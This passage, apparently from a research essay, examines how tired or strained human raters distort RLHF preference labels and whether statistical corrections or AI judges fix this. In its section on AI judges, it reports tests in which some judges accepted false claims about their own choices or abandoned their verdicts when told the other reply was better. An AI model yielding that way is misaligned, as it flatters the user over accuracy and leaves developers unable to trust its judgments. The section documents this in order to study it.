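If each comparison takes three minutes, one rater would need 31.5 hours to do 630 repeats. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the union survey, that would cost about $470 and produce few new labels. Checking every rater this way would be too expensive, but checking for a shift shared by the whole group is affordable. Evaluations at Cohere use 65 raters on average, so ten repeats each would give 650. If the raters' changes are independent, that is enough to detect a five-point shift across the group when 20% of labels change.

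Both methods fail if raters recognise the test. A rater who remembers a striking reply may repeat their earlier answer and appear more consistent than they are. A longer gap makes this less likely, but also gives the rater time to change their mind for other reasons. With anchors, raters can also share the answers, or notice that a reply with a glaring error doesn't look like the rest of the queue. Developers then have to pay experts to write new anchors. Ordinary items from a rater's own queue are harder to spot and cost nothing to write.

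## Can statistics recover the judgment a rater would have given in a steadier state?

Anchor items and hidden repeats can show that raters' standards shifted, but only after the developer has paid for the labels. Statistical corrections are meant to repair those labels by estimating how much a rater's state or habits changed them, then removing that effect. Whether this can work depends first on which raters judged which prompts, and in what state.

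### Who judged what

Suppose raters compare a warm reply with a matter-of-fact one. Some prompts are about grief and others are about practical problems, and some raters are rested while others are under strain. These invented figures give the share of raters who choose the warm reply:

| Prompts | Rested raters | Strained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | 60% | 70% |
| Practical problems | 50% | 61% |

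If the vendor sends every grief prompt to strained raters and every practical one to rested raters, the developer sees only the 70% and the 50%. The whole difference could arise because warm replies really are better for grieving people or because the raters were strained, and any mixture of the two fits equally well. More labels from the same arrangement would only make the two percentages more precise.

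If the vendor assigns prompts to raters at random, the developer sees all four figures. On the log-odds scale, strain adds log(0.70/0.30) − log(0.60/0.40) = 0.44 for grief prompts and about the same for practical ones. The developer can subtract that amount from the strained raters' labels. With all four figures, the developer can also check whether the effect is the same for both kinds of prompt, which would be impossible with only two.

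Common items can replace full randomisation, just as the Rasch model can compare two examiners' severity using essays they both marked. If strained raters also judge some practical prompts, the developer sees the 61% as well and can calculate the missing 60%. But this assumes that strain affects judgments of grief prompts in the same way as judgments of practical ones. If strain changed judgments only in emotional conversations, the common items would show no effect, and the developer would not correct the distorted labels. The common items therefore have to resemble the items whose labels need correcting.

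Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs to diagnose unreliable answers: items repeated across sessions, equivalent items worded differently, a random presentation order, and raters' identities with several items for each quality they judge. Even a dataset with all of these would reveal only the difference between the two states, not whether 60% or 70% is the right figure.

### Wants and mistakes

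Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this limit. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. Even an observer who could predict every action could not work out the reward function from the actions alone, because any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

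For example, a rater who always picks the warm reply may want warmth and choose well, want accuracy and choose badly, or want nothing in particular and click out of habit. All three explanations predict the same labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify what the person wants. One possible explanation is that the person would behave this way whatever they wanted, and this is hardly more complicated than a description of the behaviour itself. Any explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse and pursues it in exactly the wrong way.

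The argument from opposites is convincing. The paper's conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones is weaker. The reason given is that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But human behaviour is complicated too, so a very complicated explanation might still be the simplest one that fits. Even then, its opposite would be about as simple, so we couldn't choose between them on simplicity alone.

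Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and can't get them from observation. They call these normative assumptions. "Rested judgments are better than exhausted ones" is an assumption of this kind.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two such assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid, some of them short-sighted or overconfident. The first was that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn the person's typical mistakes there. The second was that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the opposite explanation. Learning the agents' mistakes could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that did the learning was imprecise, and this reduced accuracy far more than the learning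 improved it.

In rating work, anchor items can serve as the tasks where we already know what the person wants. If a rater misses 10% of planted factual errors in the morning and 30% in the late afternoon, a developer could use those rates to adjust the rater's other labels. This assumes that the rater makes the same kinds of mistakes on ordinary items. Shah and colleagues call the equivalent assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

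### If the model of the rater is slightly wrong

Every correction relies on a model of how raters make mistakes, and no such model will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much errors in such a model affect the inferred reward. In their setting, an observer infers a person's goal from their actions.

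They first show that a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how hard to fire a thruster. But the proof assumes a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

Their second result is more encouraging. If behaviour responds smoothly enough to changes in the reward, then

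average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

Here c is larger when behaviour pins the reward down more tightly. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the right.

The researchers checked this with simulated players and with 10 people who played a moon-landing game. The human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily as the researchers changed its model from near-perfect play to human play. They had combined all 10 people's games into one model of human play, so the test did not measure changes within one person.

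A small error in the reward can still matter later. In the earlier example, moving a pair from 50% to 53% could more than triple the odds of a warm reply after training, even though the KL divergence between those two figures is only 0.0018. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't put a limit on the harm to a system's performance without knowing where people will use it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to Hong and colleagues' use of the distance between two reward functions to measure error. Two reward functions can be very close yet favour opposite replies, if one scores a reply 0.01 above the alternative and the other scores it 0.01 below. Doubling every reward, on the other hand, produces a distant function that ranks everything the same way. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero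 only when two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. They find that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They add that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether their smoothness condition usually holds.

The objection matters for close pairs of replies, where a shift of a point or two reverses the preference. Neither paper studies such pairs, so neither gives the likely size of the error in RLHF.

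Developers who leave labels uncorrected are still assuming a model of rater error, because Bradley-Terry treats raters' mistakes as noise. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared an observer who knew what kind of irrationality a person had with one who always assumed noise. Wrongly assuming noise did much more damage than the irrationality itself. This favours correcting labels when a developer knows what kind of mistake raters are making.

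### Estimating each rater's error rates

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each rater makes mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. Several raters have to judge each item. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority's verdicts, then repeats two steps until the results settle:

1. Estimate each rater's error rates from the current answers.
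2. Update the answers, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.

Suppose half of all outputs are harmful, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60%. If the first rater calls an output harmful and the other two call it harmless, the odds that it is harmful are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or a probability of 80%, so the method labels it harmful even though most of the raters called it harmless.

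The calculation multiplies the raters' odds because it assumes they make mistakes independently, which is false when their judgments shift in the same direction. If eight raters out of ten are under strain and overlook the same kind of harm, the first guess for those outputs will be "harmless". The eight will then look accurate and the two rested raters will seem to raise false alarms, so the next round will give the rested raters less weight.

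Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite explanation appears here too. Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" in every answer and assuming that every rater is usually wrong fits the labels just as well. Starting from the majority's verdicts rules this out by assuming that raters are usually right.

The basic method also gives each rater one set of error rates for the whole dataset. A developer could treat the same person in the morning and in the evening as two raters, which might work if people tire at different times. If everyone tires together, the method again takes agreement among the evening labels as evidence that they are right. A choice between two honest replies that differ in tone may also have no right answer to estimate, so the method would count a rater's unusual taste as a high error rate.

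### Assuming that a known share of labels is wrong

A simpler correction assumes that some fixed share of labels, ε, points the wrong way by accident. Then

true share for A = (observed share for A − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If 70% of labels favour A and the share of wrong labels, ε, is 20%, the true share favouring A is 83%. Noise-tolerant training losses build this adjustment into the reward model, which would learn a gap of 1.6 instead of 0.85. But the developer has to know ε. If only 10% of the labels were wrong, the true share is 75% and the gap should be 1.1, so a correction that assumes 20% makes the gap too large.

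This correction can restore a gap that noise has shrunk, but it can't reverse a majority. In the earlier pair, a shift towards warmth cut the accurate reply's share from 52% to 49%. With ε at 20%, the formula moves the 49% to 48.3%, further from the true 52%.

Using a separate error rate for each direction could fix this. If strain turns 6% of choices for the accurate reply into choices for the warm one, and never the reverse, then an observed share of 49% for the accurate reply implies a true share of 0.49/0.94, or 52%. But a developer who knew those rates would already have measured the effect of strain.

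### Terms for the rater and the hour

A developer can also add the rater to the Bradley-Terry formula. The usual way is to multiply the gap between the two scores by a number β, which is higher for more consistent raters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

(This β is unrelated to the penalty in the training score.) *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions several projects that let β depend on the rater, the rater's expertise or the type of feedback. A lower β for a hurried rater accounts for the way hurry makes preferences look weaker. But a lower β can't correct a change in how much the rater cares about warmth, because β changes the size of a gap but never its sign.

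Correcting that change requires a term for the quality in question:

log-odds of A = rA − rB + δ × strain × (warmth of A − warmth of B)

Here δ is the extra weight that strain gives to warmth. In the grief-prompt example, δ would be about 0.44 if the replies differed by one point of warmth. After fitting the model, the developer would set strain to zero and train the AI on rA and rB alone.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a model that would need a separate score for each output in every rater state, but they don't try to estimate those scores.

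Even with good records, estimating such terms takes a lot of labels. With 100 labels in each cell of the grief row, the estimate of 0.44 would have a standard error of about 0.30, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 labels per cell, the standard error falls to 0.09. A developer could estimate a shift shared by hundreds of raters, but not a separate shift for each rater and hour.

The influence of recent items is easier to model, because the software records what each rater has just seen. A simple correction would estimate the previous score's effect on the current one, as Mathur and colleagues did for translation ratings, and subtract it. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, explored more elaborate ways to remove the influence of recent experience from a series of ratings. Mozer, Link and Pashler, in *An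 Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure For Improving The Reliability Of Human Judgments*, looked for a method that works without known correct answers.

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) instead assumes that each rating depends on how the item compares with all the items so far. An evaluator who has seen only two essays has little idea whether the better one deserves a 9. The model leaves out the previous score's influence on the next one. It also leaves out evaluators who realise they were too generous early on but keep the same scale out of fairness, so a correction could wrongly undo that decision.

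### Scores on incompatible scales

A correction can do harm if it relies on too simple a picture of how raters differ. John Langford, programme chair of a machine-learning conference in 2012, tried adjusting reviewers' scores for their scoring habits and found the result "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018) cite this experience in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* and look for a method that assumes almost nothing about the scales reviewers use, only that each reviewer gives a better item a higher score.

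In their basic problem, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. One reviewer may be far more generous than the other, so it seems impossible to tell which item is better. They prove that no fixed rule, including "pick the higher score", can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scales. But a rule with some randomness can:

probability of picking the item with the higher score = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

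Suppose item A is worth 0.8 and item B 0.4, and one reviewer adds a full point to every score. If the generous reviewer gets A, the scores are 1.8 and 0.4, and the rule picks A 79% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets B, the scores are 0.8 and 1.4, and the rule picks A 31% of the time. The average is 55%, which beats chance because the gap between the scores is larger when the generous reviewer gets the better item, so the rule follows the scores more often when they rank the items correctly.

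The gain is small. In simulations with one generous reviewer, the rule was right about 54% of the time. But when both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. Wang and Shah tested the rule only in simulations and had peer review in mind, not quick online tasks where people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

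The method would do little for most preference labels. They come from comparisons, which already remove differences in how raters use a scale. The method also assumes that each reviewer ranks items correctly, so it would not correct for a rater whose ranking changes because they start to put warmth ahead of accuracy.

### Response times

Response times could help to correct for hurry. Combining the diffusion model's two formulas gives

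drift² = ½ × log-odds of A × (2P − 1) / average decision time

Here P is the share of choices for A, and the drift is how strongly the rater prefers A. The formula gives a drift of 0.58 for both the careful and the hurried rater in the earlier table, and 0.29 for the rater with weaker evidence. It recovers these values exactly only because the model generated the numbers in the table.

People also decide quickly when the answer is obvious, so giving less weight to labels just because they were fast would discount some of the best ones. A careful rater with a drift of 2 would choose A 98% of the time and take 0.48 units, about half as long as on the closer pair.

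Decision times for chatbot replies are also hard to measure. A rater who takes three minutes may have checked a fact, read slowly or answered the door. Echenique and colleagues found their small improvement in choices between sums of money, which involve almost no reading. Response times also can't identify a rater who takes the usual time but cares more than usual about warmth.

### An AI that looks for biased choices

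Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label. An AI reads the prompt, the two replies and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), θ is the estimate at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4.

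| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 |
| 35% | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 45% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.002 |

This comes close to either keeping a label or ignoring it. Suppose a pair has one label for the correct answer and three for a biased one. An ordinary reward model puts the correct answer 1.1 points behind. If the AI gives the correct choice a D of 20% and the biased ones a D of 60%, the best fit puts the correct answer about 5.6 points ahead.

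The experiments used questions designed to trigger known biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. They tend to say she is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. The researchers turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer the bias would produce.

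The researchers simulated the labels rather than collecting them from human raters, by default with three biased labels for each correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, an open language model. They then tested the trained model on 2,900 new questions covering 29 biases. Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% correctly.

| Correct labels to biased labels | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
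|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random | 49.3% | 83.7% |

On a smaller set of 205 questions, with 21 kept for testing, the adjusted version scored 49.2%, against 9–10% for the alternatives. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method also worked with a second model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training didn't significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

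The gains over a fixed β are large, but a fixed β could not have corrected the bias. Using 0.1 or 0.5 for every label changes the size of the learned gap but still ranks the biased answer higher. Choosing β at random doesn't help either, because biased labels still outnumber correct ones. Ignoring the simulated raters and training on the AI's own verdicts would have been a harder comparison.

The results suggest that most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's verdicts. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases where the AI picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers note that these poor verdicts didn't make the model any less accurate, but with a fixed β it was already getting only 1.8% of answers right overall, so it had little room to get worse.

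The AI also had some help. For the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which it tended to get things backwards, and reversed its scores for those. With 29 biases, that is 580 examples. After this adjustment, it identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. A developer who wanted to do the same would need to know which bias each prompt might trigger, and ordinary preference data don't include that information. (On the smaller dataset, a stronger AI, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, was right 98% of the time with no adjustment.)

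Horter and colleagues tested how much error the method tolerates by adding noise to the AI's scores until the AI was right only 57% of the time. The resulting values of β still favoured correct labels on balance. They calculated the weights but did not train new models with them.

Another of their tests, on the smaller dataset, is more relevant to rater state. It based β only on whether a question was likely to trigger a bias, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen. The trained model got 9.4% of answers right, no better than with a fixed β, because both choices on a question received the same weight and the biased majority still outweighed the rest.

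A developer who gave less weight to every label made after 4pm would face the same problem. If raters judged some pairs only in the late afternoon, all the labels on those pairs would lose the same share of their weight, and the majority verdict would stay the same. Lowering the weight helps only where other raters judged similar pairs earlier in the day.

The AI in this method isn't given the time of day, the rater's workload or the previous items, so a tired rater and a rested one who make the same choice get the same β. It could detect the effects of tiredness only if they included recognisable mistakes, such as choosing a reply with an invented date. When both replies are honest and one is warmer, there is no correct answer to compare with the rater's choice. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend doing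 so only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly.

### Testing a correction on tired raters

No published study appears to have tested any of these corrections on raters known to be tired, upset or strained. The work on recent items comes closest, because it deals with an influence that affects real people's ratings. Huang's models of changing severity fitted real creativity scores, but nobody knew why the raters' severity had changed.

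A fairly simple direct test would have raters judge a set of pairs when rested and the same pairs, in random order, near the end of a long shift. The developer would fit the correction on half of the pairs and apply it to the late labels for the other half. A useful correction would bring those labels closer to the rested ones, and do so more than rescaling every gap uniformly would.

The developer should also compare correcting the affected labels with deleting them. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and the rest cover the same kinds of prompt, deletion increases the standard errors by only about 12% and doesn't require a model of how strain affects ratings. Correction is more valuable when strained raters supplied nearly all the labels for some kind of prompt, such as conversations about grief. The developer would then need to buy a small set of labels from rested raters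 on those prompts, because the shift can't be estimated from the original data.

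## Do AI judges avoid the problem?

A developer who can't correct tired raters' labels could use an AI judge, which doesn't get tired. An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two outputs, often with a list of written criteria, and picks the better output or scores each one. It has no moods and can label at any hour.

An AI judge can still pick up the effects of human raters' tiredness and mood, because developers often use human labels to train and check it. WIRED reported, in a story reposted on Slashdot, that GlobalLogic, a company whose raters score Google's AI, seemed to be using those raters to train an AI system meant to replace them. If tired raters give too little weight to accuracy, a judge trained on their labels will do the same at any time of day.

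### Fifteen judges and a false statement

AI judges have faults of their own. Wu, whose human participants missed 91% of secretly swapped choices, ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. Each judge compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the reply it had rejected, and asked it to say more.

Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Each judge's explanation was still in the conversation, so the judge could use it to catch the error. When Wu had the judges give only a choice, without an explanation, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges caught nearly every false statement with or without an explanation.

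In another version, Wu described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.)

None of this is fatigue. DeepSeek-R1 hadn't been working for longer when it failed. It was the same model with less text to read, and that text held its only record of its choice. A new conversation would help where rest wouldn't, and the same is true of the sequence effect that Temkit found in AI judges. A developer can prevent that effect by starting a new conversation for every pair, which is impossible with a person.

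Wu's tests are more relevant when a judge sees someone else's opinion, for instance in a discussion between several judges, than in ordinary labelling, where software records the first choice and nobody argues with it. Most of the fifteen models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

### Order and repetition

Many AI judges favour a reply because of whether it appears first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, showing each pair of replies in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first reply half the time, so the table gives order bias as the distance from 50%, in either direction.

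| Judge | Order bias (percentage points) | Agreement with people's preferences | Agreement with known correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 82.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The judges differ far more on questions with a correct answer than on matters of preference. The preference figures leave out pairs that people called ties. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement corresponds to only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they attribute the drop to correcting for chance. But with three equally common answers, that correction would give (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78, so the rest of the drop probably comes from counting the ties. The researchers also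 switched off some models' usual step-by-step reasoning, so those models might judge better in ordinary use.

Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias and was also the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. A developer who tested only its consistency would rate it highly and miss the bias.

Order bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in the test above. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where judges compared summaries in both orders, it picked whichever summary came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on only one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the bias is strongest when two replies are close in quality, which is also when a head start has the most effect in the diffusion model.

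The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the AI judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and to treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the effect of order for several judges at once, removes it, and then uses a small number of human comparisons to align the result with people's preferences.

AI judges can also change their answers at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small, older OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of replies 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. Ignoring ties, two runs would agree at least 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the people who repeated their choices after three days. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different replies and Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs. It took 11 runs for a majority vote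 to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the replies between runs, so order bias may explain some of these changes. Yagubyan also reports that one judge favoured the first reply, but bases this on the same counts. Because the order was shuffled, those counts can show which reply a judge prefers or which position it prefers, but not both.

### New versions

An AI judge's standard can change suddenly when its developer releases a new version, whereas a human rater's may drift over weeks. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a score on the "accept" side 52 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6. Rerunning either version on a sample of 24 papers moved only one across the accept threshold. Telling both versions that the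 conference accepts about 30% of papers did not close the gap.

Most of this change looks like harsher marking. The two versions' rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, so much of the change would not have shown up if the judges had compared papers instead of scoring them. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more on the smaller sample, however, so the newer version did rank some papers differently. It also listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version, and another AI found that the papers' text supported most of the criticisms from both. The newer version may therefore be identifying more real weaknesses as well as marking more harshly.

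Newer judges aren't always harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while Gemma showed no clear change on the main set. The update to Mistral-Small was the most damaging, because the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one and could list more defects in the flawed proposals, so a developer who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem.

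These faults need different remedies. If all the scores have moved together, the developer can adjust them. If the order has changed, no adjustment of the old scores will recover the new ones, so the developer has to score everything again. If nearly all the scores are identical, the judge is useless for that task. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals to find out which fault has occurred.

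Methods from exam scoring also work on AI judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays. Each judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. All five version changes shifted severity, by up to 133 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and calibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove.

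A developer needs the same check after editing a judge's instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it scores. It simulates an unannounced update by instructing the judge to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure between two.

### Mixing human and AI labels

AI labels cost so little that a developer may want to add them to a human dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) took 155,577 comparisons made by users of a public chatbot-testing site and had a Gemini model label the same pairs. The model's labels matched the users' 68% of the time. The mismatches weren't necessarily the model's errors, since people often disagree with each other too.

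Whether mixing helps depends on how biased the AI labels are and how many human labels the developer already has. Suppose people are evenly split between two kinds of reply, and an AI judge favours one of them by 54% to 46%. The developer has 10,000 AI labels and wants to estimate people's real preference. By Kahneman's formula for bias and noise, the expected squared errors, in squared percentage points, are:

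| Labels used | With 100 human labels | With 10,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 25 | 0.25 |
| AI only | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| All labels, counted equally | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| All labels, with the best weights | 9.8 | 0.25 |

Adding AI labels helps when the developer has few human labels, especially if each human label gets much more weight than each AI label. Once there are many human labels, the AI labels add almost nothing, and giving them equal weight makes the estimate much worse. The best weights depend on the size of the AI's bias, so the developer needs some pairs that both people and the AI have labelled.

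The table also assumes that the human labels are unbiased. If fatigue shifted the human labels in one direction and the AI's labels were shifted in the other, mixing them could bring the estimate closer to the raters' rested judgment. Mixing would not remove the shift if both were shifted in the same direction, as they might be if the developer had trained the AI on those raters' labels.

Developers can also use human labels to guide AI judges instead of combining human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving several AI judges examples to use when labelling a new pair, chosen from similar pairs that people have already labelled. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses people's comments on two replies to the same prompt, either showing the comments to the judge as it scores or training a reward model on them. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing a fixed budget,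 treats human comparisons as a way to recalibrate biased AI labels without paying for exact answers.

In these methods, a small number of human labels can influence a very large number of AI labels. A change in the raters' state, such as fatigue, while they wrote the examples could affect all the AI labels. But with so few human labels to collect, a developer can more easily use rested raters and get a second opinion.

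### Human labels that came from an AI

Some labels that developers buy as human may come from an AI. The September 2026 reports of this trace back to the news site 404 Media. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

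The evidence comes from anonymous contractors and internal documents. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI, and another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. This is good evidence that some contractors use AI, but it doesn't show how common the practice is or how many preference labels it affected.

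The contractor with the letter said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. If boredom or tiredness leads raters to hand their work to a chatbot, it could affect the labels without changing the raters' own judgment. The labels might even look unusually consistent.

Such labels also make AI judges seem to agree with people more than they do. Suppose a judge really agrees with people 68% of the time, but a fifth of the "human" labels used to test it are copies of its own verdicts. Its measured agreement would be 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 74%. The copies are hard to catch. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording and work finished very quickly.

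### One error in every label

The best argument for AI judges is that their errors are repeatable and easy to test for. Checking human raters for a small shift in their ratings can take hundreds of items repeated without telling them, and some raters would remember the items. An AI judge that starts each comparison in a new conversation has no memory of earlier ones, so a developer can reverse the order of every pair, or add a warm opening sentence to one reply, and see whether the verdict changes. After fixing any fault this reveals, the developer can relabel the whole dataset.

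The main argument against AI judges is that a single judge can put the same error into every label, while human raters have different quirks that partly cancel out. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour their own writing, and perhaps any text that is predictable to them. Asking the same judge again doesn't remove this preference. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made judges' scores more stable but no more accurate.

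Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and they may not. All twenty models in Guo's study, from three companies, avoided the ends of the four-point scale. They gave one of the two middle scores in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72.

The case for AI judges is therefore strongest where a developer can recognise a mistake. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' tests matched about 96% of known correct answers, and fact-checking is the work tired people seem most likely to skip. Horter and colleagues, who used an AI to detect biased choices, also worked with questions that had correct answers. When two honest replies differ only in warmth, a developer must ask people to find out whether a judge favours one too strongly, and their answers may depend on the state they are in.
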